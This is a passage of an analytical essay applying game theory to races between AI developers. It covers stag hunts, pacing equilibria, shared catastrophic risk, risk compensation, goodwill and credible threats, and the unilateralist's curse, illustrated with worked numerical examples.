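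Developers could also try to earn trust by taking risks. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute among scholars of international relations about whether states can do this. One side holds that states have to assume the worst about each other. The other thinks that well-meaning states can always find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be convincing but is not too dangerous to make. In the model here, a developer that pauses first loses (1 − q)(W − L)/2 if its rival builds anyway. This loss is smaller for friendlier developers, so they can make the first move more easily.

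### When each side expects the other to build

Even the threat of an enormous catastrophe may not stop a race already under way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players each deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. If the AI turns out to be uncontrolled, both players suffer equally, whichever one deployed it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

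The same cancellation occurs in the stag hunt, so D doesn't appear in (1 − q)(W − L)/2, the amount A loses by pausing while B builds. If A is certain that B will build, no increase in D will make A pause. Tan's result is compatible with the stable pause because Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, while *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* covers the case where it might not. But developers racing today probably expect their rivals to build, so Tan's case may be the more realistic starting point.

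Similarity also matters a great deal in this case, since only W − L remains after D cancels out. D cancels only if A's choice has no effect on how dangerous B's AI is. Suppose that q is 20% if both developers race, but 15% if B can build alone without hurrying. For the milder rivals (L = 0), A can expect −1.35 if it lets B go ahead and −1.4 if it races, so this small gain in safety is enough that A should pause even though B is building. For the bitter rivals (L = −1), A can expect −2.2 if it lets B go ahead and −1.8 if it races, so it should race.

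Tan adds that a developer who thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to go first, and that this reason gets stronger as the potential catastrophe gets larger. But this reason comes from a disagreement about the danger, and it can arise between rivals who want the same things.

### If a pause only delays the AI

So far we have assumed that a pause means nobody ever builds the AI. Under most proposals, developers would stop only until they could build it safely, and then one of them would. In that case A can no longer ignore B's values, because B may be the one that builds it.

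Take the extreme version, in which a mutual pause removes all the danger and each developer then has an even chance of winning. Pausing together is now worth (W + L)/2 rather than 0. A developer that breaks the pause raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to 100%, and accepts a risk of q. The pause is stable if

q > (W − L)/(2(W − D)) = e/2.

The threshold is now half the enmity. With W = 1 and D = −9, it is 10% if L = −1, 5% if L = 0, and 0 if L = 1. Friendly developers also no longer have a reason to prefer racing to pausing, because all they lose by waiting is time. Shared values therefore help an agreement to build AI later and safely much more than an agreement never to build it.

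Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their model, one of two countries always develops the AI, and each can speed up by neglecting risk, which harms both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the gap between first and second place, exceeds that shared harm. Otherwise, both countries can settle on the slower course. If speeding up raises a country's chance from 50% to 75%, and first place is worth 1 more than second, the shared harm has to exceed 0.25 for restraint to be stable. If the gap is only 0.2, the harm has to exceed only 0.05.

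Roussel and colleagues also assume that somebody wins after a pause, but in their model racing only improves a state's odds of winning, and a state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. With two evenly matched states and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if enmity is below about 0.39. Below about 0.10, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those two values, the states are in a stag hunt.

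The result changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused or both raced. It then pauses whatever its rival does if enmity is below about 0.43, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a disaster. The trailing state joins the pause only if enmity is below about 0.22. Between those values, the leader pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. An agreement would then depend on how the trailing state feels about losing, not only on the leader's goodwill.

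### Whether racing serves the racer

All these calculations assume that developers know what is good for them. Grace doubts it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace compares the race to cities hauling in wooden horses. Grace also imagines champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which is a bad way to win.

People cite the race to excuse imposing great risks on others, and to argue that nobody could persuade the other side to stop. Grace points out that both arguments hold only if the incentives are those of a race. In a stag hunt, mutual building is also an equilibrium, so two developers who are racing may each be responding as well as they can to the other, even though both would prefer to stop together. An observer therefore can't tell from the racing alone whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In Time, Grace compares the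 situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everybody could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, believing they can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too.

A leader can reply that the danger is small or the prize enormous. In the comments under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reader observed that a catastrophe "just kills everyone", while the winner could direct the resources of the whole reachable universe. q* rises to 50% if winning is as good as a catastrophe is bad, and to 90% if winning is nine times as good as a catastrophe is bad. The reader didn't expect real leaders to reason on that scale. But a leader may hope that superintelligence will cure ageing, and if it is delayed, they could die before it arrives. A leader who would soon die of old age or illness anyway also has less to lose in a catastrophe. The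 post's author thought that heads of AI companies might take this into account, but that most government leaders currently don't.

Governments have other reasons to value winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a very high W and a low L. A leader who believes the slogan and thinks engineers will probably keep AI under control is, by their own estimates, in a prisoner's dilemma. Telling them that the race is a stag hunt won't help unless they also change their mind about the stakes or the risk.

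It may be hard to hold both beliefs at once, though. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that no country won lasting power by being first with electricity, cars or computers. If AI is like them, the loser catches up and the race hardly matters. Coming first would be decisive if an AI improved itself so quickly that a lead of a few months became insurmountable. But nobody would then have time to find and fix its faults, so its makers would also be most likely to lose control. Katzke and Futerman make the same argument about military dominance. If they and Alexander are right, W and q tend to be high together, and a leader who justifies racing by the size of the prize must also accept a greater danger.

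A decisive prize would also make rivals desperate. Katzke and Futerman think that a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack its rival's data centres, hoping the war would stay limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more doubtful, because officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear-armed opponent is dangerous, but it doesn't rule out an attack. If building alone carried a 5% chance of a war as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold for q in the example with D = −9 would fall from 10% to 5.3%. Fear of war would then make a pause easier to keep, though the two countries might like each other no more than before.

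### If the loser's AI can escape too

The 2026 post assumes that the first superintelligence determines the final outcome. If its owner controls it, it can stop any dangerous AI that comes later. Under that assumption, a developer that joins a race doesn't increase the danger, because it only changes whose AI might escape.

Suppose instead that the loser's AI is also uncontrolled with probability q, and that if it is, it causes a catastrophe half the time even when the winner controls its own. With q = 20%, a single builder still creates a 20% risk, but two now create a 28% risk. If L = 0, A can expect −1.8 if it pauses while B builds, and −2.16 if it builds too. A should then pause whatever B does, so the required trust falls from 29% to 0. If L = −1, A still does slightly better by building if B builds (−2.52 rather than −2.6), but the required trust falls from 44% to about 7%.

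More generally, let r be the chance that a loser's uncontrolled AI causes a catastrophe when the winner's AI is under control. A developer should stay out of a race that its rival has already started if

qr > e/(2 − e).

With an enmity of 1 this never happens, because qr would have to exceed 1. With an enmity of 0.1 it happens once qr exceeds about 5%. If q is also above q*, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, which the post calls a harmony game. Shared values can then make a developer pause even if its rival doesn't, which they couldn't do in the basic model.

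The size of r depends on how completely the winner's AI can control what others do. A winner that can't stop a rival's AI from destroying the world probably can't dominate the rival either, so a high r would usually come with a lower W and a less bad L. Developers who expect a winner to have only limited power therefore have less reason to race.

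## Restraint over time, with and without goodwill

In the games so far, each developer chooses only once. Real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other for years, and if one breaks an agreement, its rival may soon start racing again. Even selfish players can cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because each can make its future behaviour depend on what the other does now. If that works for AI, developers may not need shared values to hold back.

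### Pacing between firms that care only about profit

Economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh test this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared in September 2026 as several heads of AI companies were endorsing pacing. Their model has two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or risk per unit of time, can grow as capability rises further above the threshold.

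Until a catastrophe happens, a firm with capability x whose rival has capability y earns profits at the rate

exp(αx − βy),

where α is greater than β. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profits, its rival's progress lowers them by less, and both earn more if they advance together.

Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year and they run no risk. For simplicity, assume the annual risk is the same however far above the threshold the firms are.

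If that risk is below 5%, racing is the only stable outcome. Two racing firms gain 5 percentage points of growth and take on a less than 5% risk of losing everything, so both are better off racing than pacing. This resembles the deadlock between friendly rivals in the one-shot game.

When the risk is between 5% and 10%, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Pacing is stable because if one firm sped up, its rival would soon do the same, leaving both worse off than before. Racing is also stable because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for only a short spell of safety. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh that corresponds to a risk of 9% here, pacing together is worth 16% more to each firm than racing together, but a firm with a small lead would lose about 1.5% by slowing down alone until its rival caught up.

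If the risk is above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. A firm that is slightly ahead can slow to the threshold until its rival catches up, and nobody is in danger in the meantime. Slowing reduces the firm's annual profit growth from 20% to 10%, but avoiding a risk of more than 10% is worth that even if the rival never slows down.

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety progress lowers both, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%.

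So two firms that are indifferent to each other can pace if each would respond to the other's dash with its own and the danger is great enough. They may also fail to pace, even when both would prefer it. Like the stag hunt, the model doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach between the cutoffs.

The firms' starting point also matters. If capability is already well above the threshold, the existing AI remains dangerous while they wait for safety to catch up. In a long wait they then lose growth without removing much of the risk, and beyond a certain point they would rather keep racing. The table gives the longest pause that two equally advanced firms in the example would accept if they discount future profits at 30% a year. Its last column is about secrecy.

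| Annual risk above the threshold | Stable outcomes | Longest pause they would accept | Longest delay in noticing a dash that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Racing | None | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 9% | Racing or pacing | 15 months | 6 years |
| 12% | Pacing | 22 months | Any |

### When progress is hidden

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only on release, some time after development. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lead that its rival can never close, even if the rival starts racing once it finds out. A longer delay makes the lead larger and cheating more tempting. At a risk of 6%, the firms in the example can keep pacing only if they would detect each other's secret racing within about 10 months.

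Hidden progress does the most harm just above the lower cutoff, where pacing is barely better than racing. Above the upper cutoff, secrecy no longer matters, because a firm would rather pace even if it never expected its rival to respond to a dash. But in this version, racing together remains an equilibrium at any delay, because neither firm can see the other slow down in time to respond.

Firms could shorten the delay by letting outsiders report on their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, as an evaluator that could work inside a firm. Like inspections in the one-shot game, these reports would make up for some missing trust.

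The model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it assumes that a hidden AI earns nothing and threatens nobody until its release. If an unreleased AI could escape from its developer's computers, racing ahead in secret would endanger both firms before the rival or the public knew about it.

### What values add to pacing

In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted any of the harm that a catastrophe does to the rest of society. If a firm cares about that harm as much as about losing its own future profits, it in effect counts every percentage point of risk twice, and the cutoffs in the example fall to 2.5% and 5%. This doesn't require the firms to like each other or to agree on anything except that a catastrophe would be terrible for people.

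Goodwill between the firms works differently. Fudenberg and Koh don't model it, but one can add it by letting each firm count its rival's profits at a fraction k of its own. This doesn't change the risk at which two equal firms prefer pacing together to racing together, because they earn the same as each other in both cases. It does make a leader more willing to slow down alone, since its rival gains from that. The cutoff above which racing stops being stable becomes

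(1 − g)(α − kβ)/(1 + k).

In the example, it falls from 10% when k = 0 to 7% when k = 0.25 and 5% when k = 0.5. When k = 0.5, racing is no longer stable at any level of risk where both firms would rather pace. Pacing is therefore possible without goodwill in this model, but goodwill can stop two firms from being stuck in a race that neither wants. Shared values had roughly the same effect in the stag hunt.

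### Why a harm that falls on both sides may not deter

Tan, whose paper first appeared in December 2025, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about two states racing to deploy a powerful AI. As in a stag hunt where the rival is sure to build, a harm that falls on both states does not affect either state's decision.

Suppose that a safe AI is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, that deployment costs 20, and that the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each state 1,000. The state that deploys first can expect

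0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 20 = −140,

and the state that lets its rival deploy can expect

0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Deploying leaves the state with a large expected loss, but that loss is 60 smaller than if it lets the rival deploy. The expected loss of 200 from a catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out, and the difference depends only on the prize and the cost of deployment. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 instead, the expected payoffs would be −1,940 and −2,000, and the difference would still be 60.

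With these numbers, a state that expects its rival to deploy will do so first if the prize is worth more than 20/0.8 = 25. A state with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than (20 + 200)/0.8 = 275. Tan's "suicide region", where states deploy at an expected loss, therefore runs from 25 to 275. If the cost of a catastrophe rises to 10,000, the upper end moves to 2,525 and the lower end stays at 25. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state would compare −140 with 0 rather than with −200, and so would not fire.

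The two papers are compatible on whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a catastrophe hits both sides equally, and it fails to stop the race when the risk is between the two cutoffs and each firm expects the other to keep racing. Tan assumes from the start that each state expects this of the other. If one state's waiting meant that both waited, the sum for waiting would no longer contain the 200, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

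The papers also differ in how a race ends. In Tan's model, deployment is a single, irreversible step. A state that dashes ahead either wins, leaving its rival with nothing, or causes a catastrophe, and the rival has no chance to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead is worth only the extra profits it brings, and the firm that is behind keeps earning and can always speed up. A firm therefore gains little by dashing ahead if its rival soon follows.

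Pacing therefore looks most realistic while AI companies are competing for customers with successive models, none of which settles the contest. Tan's model is closer to a final stretch in which one more step might bring permanent dominance. Tan says the effect of monitoring also depends on how close a rival is to deploying. If inspectors can show that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader has time to judge the AI on its merits. But if a state that is behind sees that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe AI to avoid losing everything. Developers who expect to race in the final stretch also have a reason to want a lead when it begins, which could make pacing harder long before then.

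The models also have different implications for "warning shots", limited disasters that might frighten developers into cooperating. Tan expects them to achieve little unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe AI. However, only the size of a catastrophe cancels out, not its likelihood. If a disaster convinced both states that the AI had only a 40% chance of being safe, the prize would have to exceed 50, rather than 25, for them to race to deploy. They would still race for a prize of 100. In the pacing example, by contrast, a disaster that raised both firms' estimate of the annual risk from 6% to 12% would make racing unstable.

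Goodwill is more useful than fear in Tan's setting, because enough goodwill would persuade a state to wait, while no amount of additional fear would. If the state that waits values its rival's success at 75, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 75 − 200 = −140, the same as from deploying first. If it values that success more highly, it should wait, though that is a lot of goodwill to ask of two states.

### A hostile laggard

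*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a developer that is behind and getting desperate, a case neither of these other models covers in much depth. In each period, each of two states can wait until it understands a risky technology better, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version offers the best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. The laggard's choice depends on its enmity toward its rival and on how good its own technology already is.

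A simplified case shows why both hostility and capability matter. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. On the scale used for enmity, its own win is worth 0, a rival's win −e and a catastrophe −1. If it uses its poorly understood technology now, it has a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise it loses. Its expected payoff is −0.1 − 0.7e if it gambles and −e if it waits, so it should gamble if e is greater than 1/3. If its technology gave it only a 2% chance of winning, it should gamble only if e were greater than about 0.83. A friendly laggard therefore accepts defeat, as does a hostile one whose technology is hopeless, while one that is both hostile and capable risks a catastrophe.

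A hostile state that lags behind may become less dangerous if it catches up, because it can then compete using a technology it understands. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone should help it, since help might improve a hopeless technology just enough to make gambling on it attractive.

Many of the results in *Safety Not Guaranteed* change direction with the circumstances, but greater enmity between states either raises the risk of disaster or has no effect on it, at least if the states settle on the safest equilibrium available to them. Enmity can raise the risk because it is their reason for cutting corners.

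### How safer technology can increase the risk

A small advance in safety can leave even friendly rivals worse off. Cautious states leave a powerful technology alone when it is too dangerous to use, but they may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Researchers call this risk compensation.

Suppose a state can choose between two versions of a technology. The familiar version has a 50% chance of winning the race and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The powerful version has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't cause one, an 80% chance of winning the race. On the same scale as before, a state with an enmity of 0.2 can expect about −0.11 from the familiar version and −0.14 from the powerful one, so it chooses the familiar one. If researchers then cut the powerful version's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6%,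 the state can expect about −0.10 from it and switches, so their work raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 6%.

| Enmity | Risk before the safety advance | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% (familiar version) | 6% (powerful version) |
| 0.6 | 10% (powerful version) | 6% (powerful version) |

A state with an enmity of 0.6 was already using the powerful version, so the same advance makes it safer. The friendlier state starts out much safer and never becomes more dangerous than the hostile one. But it has more caution to give up, so a safety advance must be larger to do more good than harm. In this example, researchers would have to bring the risk of the powerful version below 1% to make the friendly state safer than it was at the start.

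The friendly state considers the better chance of winning worth the extra risk, so it isn't making a mistake when it switches. People outside the race, who share the risk and may not care who wins, could reasonably object. They might prefer researchers to work on the version the developers already use, or to hold back a partial improvement until it was good enough to make the powerful version safe. Holding it back would be a mistake if the developers were hostile and already using the dangerous version.

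Risk compensation is a danger when safety research makes a technology tempting before making it safe. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this problem when they pace, because they go no faster than the safety threshold allows and so run no risk, however quickly the threshold rises.

### Whether goodwill makes threats less credible

Rivals who react to each other's actions can cooperate only if each believes the other would respond to cheating. Goodwill could weaken that belief. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. For example, a child has good reason to doubt a loving parent's threat to cancel the child's birthday party.

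In *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, Alger and Weibull (2017) give a numerical example in which two players repeatedly face the same prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 10 and the other gets 0. The players try to sustain cooperation by threatening that after any betrayal, both will cheat forever.

Now suppose each player gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 + 3 = 9 to each player, and cheating a cooperative partner is worth 10 + 0 = 10, so both are still slightly tempted to cheat. After a betrayal, a victim that carries out the threat gets 2 + 1 = 3 from each round of mutual cheating. If it keeps cooperating while the other cheats, it gets 0 + 5 = 5 per round. It would therefore rather be exploited than carry out the threat, and the other player knows this.

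| Weight on the other's payoff | Would the victim carry out the threat? | When cooperation lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | If the next round counts at least 50% as much as this one |
| 0.2 | Yes | If it counts at least 37% as much |
| 0.5 | No | Never, with this threat |
| 0.8 | No, but nobody wants to cheat | Always |

A little goodwill makes cooperation easier because it reduces the temptation to cheat while keeping the threat of punishment credible. With a great deal of goodwill, the threat is unnecessary. Problems arise at weights from 1/4 to 2/3, where the players care too much about each other to carry out the punishment but not enough to be honest without it.

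How common this problem is depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation were worth 8 to each player and mutual cheating 4, Alger and Weibull find that there would be no such gap, and the players could cooperate at any level of goodwill if they were patient enough. Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, studies players who choose how large a favour to do each other, and finds that a lot depends on how much of a burden small favours are. If two players each give the other's welfare one ninth of the weight they give their own, and the burden of a favour rises with the square of its size, they would go on doing favours of 11% of the ideal size after an agreement broke down. If the burden rises with the fourth power, small favours are almost no burden and the figure is 48%. The players then have much less to lose from a breakdown, so the threat of one is a much weaker deterrent.

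There is some evidence from lending. In group lending, neighbours are responsible for each other's debts, so they have a reason to pressure anybody who doesn't pay. Nakao cites a study from Thailand in which closer ties among borrowers were associated with worse repayment, and another that attributes the failure of German-style credit cooperatives in nineteenth-century Ireland to neighbours being too close to threaten each other. Lending between neighbours is very different from AI development, but these cases show that the problem exists outside game theory.

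None of these three works is about AI, so applying them to an AI race is an inference. A developer in that race would presumably punish a rival by starting to race again, and it might hesitate to do so out of fear of a catastrophe as well as out of kindness.

Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed to pause until AI is safe, after which each will have an even chance of winning. As in the earlier games, winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe −9. A project that doesn't wait has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI. If the project that loses the race has an uncontrolled AI, it causes a catastrophe half the time, even if the winner controls its own. B is hostile and values A's win at −1, while A is very friendly and values B's win at 0.9.

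B's expected payoff is 0 if it keeps the agreement, 0.5 if it breaks it and A does nothing, and about −0.66 if it breaks it and A starts building too. A threat by A to build would therefore deter B if B believed it. But once B has started, A can expect about 0.41 if it stays out and only 0.22 if it joins, because a second project adds to the danger. A therefore won't carry out the threat, and B gains by breaking the agreement. If A instead valued B's win at 0, it would rather join the race than stay out, so B would keep the agreement.

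In this example, the world would be safer if A were less friendly, because B doesn't return A's goodwill. If B were as friendly as A, it could expect 0.95 from keeping the agreement and only 0.5 from breaking it, and neither would need to threaten the other. The inference is therefore more worrying for a friendly developer facing a hostile one than for two that wish each other well.

Pacing also doesn't always depend on a threat that hurts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can answer its rival's dash by keeping up. This is profitable, and it adds no danger because the danger depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the safety threshold. Even a kind firm would therefore do it. If following a rival makes things more dangerous, as it did for A, kindness is a bigger obstacle.

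Friendly rivals can also choose a gentler punishment. Alger and Weibull consider only the threat that both players will cheat forever. With a weight of 0.5, the players could instead agree that anyone who cheats must cooperate from then on while the other takes advantage. The victim would gladly enforce this, since it would get 10 a round rather than 9. The cheater would get 5 instead of 9, but only 3 if it refused. Cooperation then lasts if the next round counts at least 20% as much as this one, so these players need less patience than selfish players who rely on the original threat.

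For AI developers, the equivalent might be a rule that a firm caught racing must pause while the other catches up and moves ahead. A friendly firm could enforce this rule without starting a dangerous race. The rule would work only if the firm that raced still had something to lose by refusing to pause, so the other firm would have to discover the racing before it produced a decisive lead.

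## Shared values with different beliefs about the danger

The developers discussed so far have mostly agreed about how dangerous the AI is. Real developers have to guess, and two that want exactly the same future may guess differently. In that case, goodwill alone may not stop one of them from building an AI that the other expects to kill everyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all care only about the common good, when any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. In one example, scientists have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and talks about it at a conference. That scientist may have done so only because they were more optimistic than the rest,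 not because they were selfish or reckless.

Let V be the true value to the world of deploying a certain AI, so that nobody should deploy it if V is negative. Each of N developers estimates V with some random error and deploys the AI if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the probability that a given developer wrongly deploys a harmful AI is

p = 1 − F(−V),

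and the probability that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then wrongly deploys 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer wrongly deploys rises to 29% with two developers, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. No developer's estimate is biased, and the average of many estimates would be close to the truth. But whether anyone deploys depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth the more developers there are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that this could happen with AI, because even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

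These figures assume independent errors, but AI developers read the same papers and test similar systems. If half the variance in their errors came from a common source, the chance that at least one of five would deploy would fall from 58% to 41%. However, comparing their assessments would then do less to correct those errors.

The curse also applies when any one developer can block something good. If V is +1 and each of five developers has a veto, at least one will wrongly use it 58% of the time. A pause that requires every developer to join has this weakness, because a single developer that underestimates the danger can prevent it.

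### Ways to lift the curse

The table compares rules that five developers with independent errors might adopt.

| Rule | Chance of deploying a harmful AI (V = −1) | Chance of not deploying a good one (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may deploy | 58% | 0.01% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All act on their average estimate | 1% | 1% |
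| Every developer must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

When developers share values but disagree about the danger, pooling their estimates works best, but it takes time, and they may not know who else could act. The evidence may also be dangerous to share, and people often still disagree after hearing all of it.

A vote doesn't require developers to agree about the facts. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". But somebody has to decide who votes. If only those able to build the AI can vote, that excludes the public and anyone who gave up the work because they thought it was a bad idea. The voters may also include a developer that intends to ignore the result. Deferring to national law has a similar problem, because the most optimistic country then decides for the world. Biology has an encouraging precedent. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research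 on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year.

Developers can also allow for the curse without communicating, by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. Suppose the true values of such projects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 if two developers could act, and 1 if four could. With four developers, using a threshold of 1 instead of 0 cuts the chance that somebody deploys an AI worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but it also means that nobody deploys one worth +1 about 6% of the time. If one of the four ignored the threshold, the chance of a harmful deployment would rise to 21%.

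*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that careful altruists wouldn't simply act on their own impressions. An altruist's decision to publish a risky paper matters only if nobody else publishes it, and in that case the others probably think it is harmful. But if everyone reasoned this way and stayed silent, nobody could learn anything from the silence, and each person could trust their own judgement again. In the post's equilibrium, people who think the paper is good publish it only some of the time. With 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, that is about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all trusted their impressions and 2% if they took a majority vote.

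Conformity can also stop people from doing good. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others as further examples of people who did good by acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies may have discouraged independence so strongly that the curse was a useful correction. A rule against unilaterally deploying a powerful AI need not stop anyone from publishing a warning about it.

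### How likely a catastrophe is

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed, a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. These are estimates of different things, so the range exaggerates the disagreement, but even a small disagreement between developers can matter.

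In the earlier game where winning was worth 1 and a catastrophe −9, a mutual pause was stable if the probability of losing control was above 10%. Suppose A and B have identical values, so each would be just as happy for the other to win. A puts the probability at 20% and B puts it at 5%. By A's estimate, an AI that either of them builds is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. By B's, it is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so B builds it rather than agreeing to pause, even though their enmity is 0. Roussel and colleagues likewise have each state pause only if the risk is above its own threshold.

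People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much an agreement is worth. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe to 5.8% if racing carries a 75% risk, and to 3.8% if racing carries a 25% risk. The reduction is 69 percentage points in the first case and 21 in the second, so a developer that believes racing carries the lower risk has less reason to make sacrifices for the rule.

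### Whether one's own team is safer

A developer with no enmity may still want to win because it thinks its rival is careless. In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, A's expected payoff is

s(A) × P(A wins) + (1 − e) × s(B) × P(B wins),

where s(A) and s(B) are the probabilities that A and B would keep control of their AI. If e is 0 and A considers both teams equally safe, it doesn't mind who wins. But if A thinks that it would keep control 90% of the time and B only 70%, its own win is worth 0.9 to it and B's only 0.7. Between two equally safe teams, it would take an enmity of 0.22 to produce the same gap.

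This can be enough to start a race. Suppose that haste lowers a developer's chance of keeping control by 5 percentage points, and that a developer wins 75% of the time if only it is hasty. The table shows what A can expect if its enmity is 0.

| A's choice | B's choice | A thinks both are equally safe | A thinks B is 20 points less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.86 | 0.81 |
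| Careful | Hasty | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Whatever B does, A should be careful if it thinks the teams are equally safe, and hasty if it thinks B is less safe. Suppose each team thinks the other is less safe, when in fact both would keep control 90% of the time if they were careful. Both will hurry, and the risk of catastrophe will rise from 10% to 15%. Each can sincerely believe that it is protecting the future they both want. People tend to think that others want power more than they themselves do, so developers may well overrate their own caution too.

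### What the rival will do

Two developers who have identical values and consider each other equally safe require no trust in each other before pausing, so they don't need to predict each other's plans. Other developers do need to make these predictions, which can be badly wrong.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He at first decided to tell nobody, because he considered the discovery a threat to mankind. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to act, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

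*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes one's opponents more likely to race. A developer that speeds up because it expects its rival to do so may therefore give the rival a reason to speed up too, and then see the rival's response as proof that its expectation was right.

### When rivals reveal their progress

Rivals might avoid such mistakes by showing each other their progress. In the earlier racing models, this made rivals more careful if they were far apart but more reckless if they were nearly level. Sharing progress compared more favorably with secrecy when luck played a large part.

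Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the more luck there is, the less a developer gains by cutting corners. As luck increases, developers who know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, even when they are equally capable. Those who know only their own capability change much more slowly, because a weak developer still suspects that it is behind.

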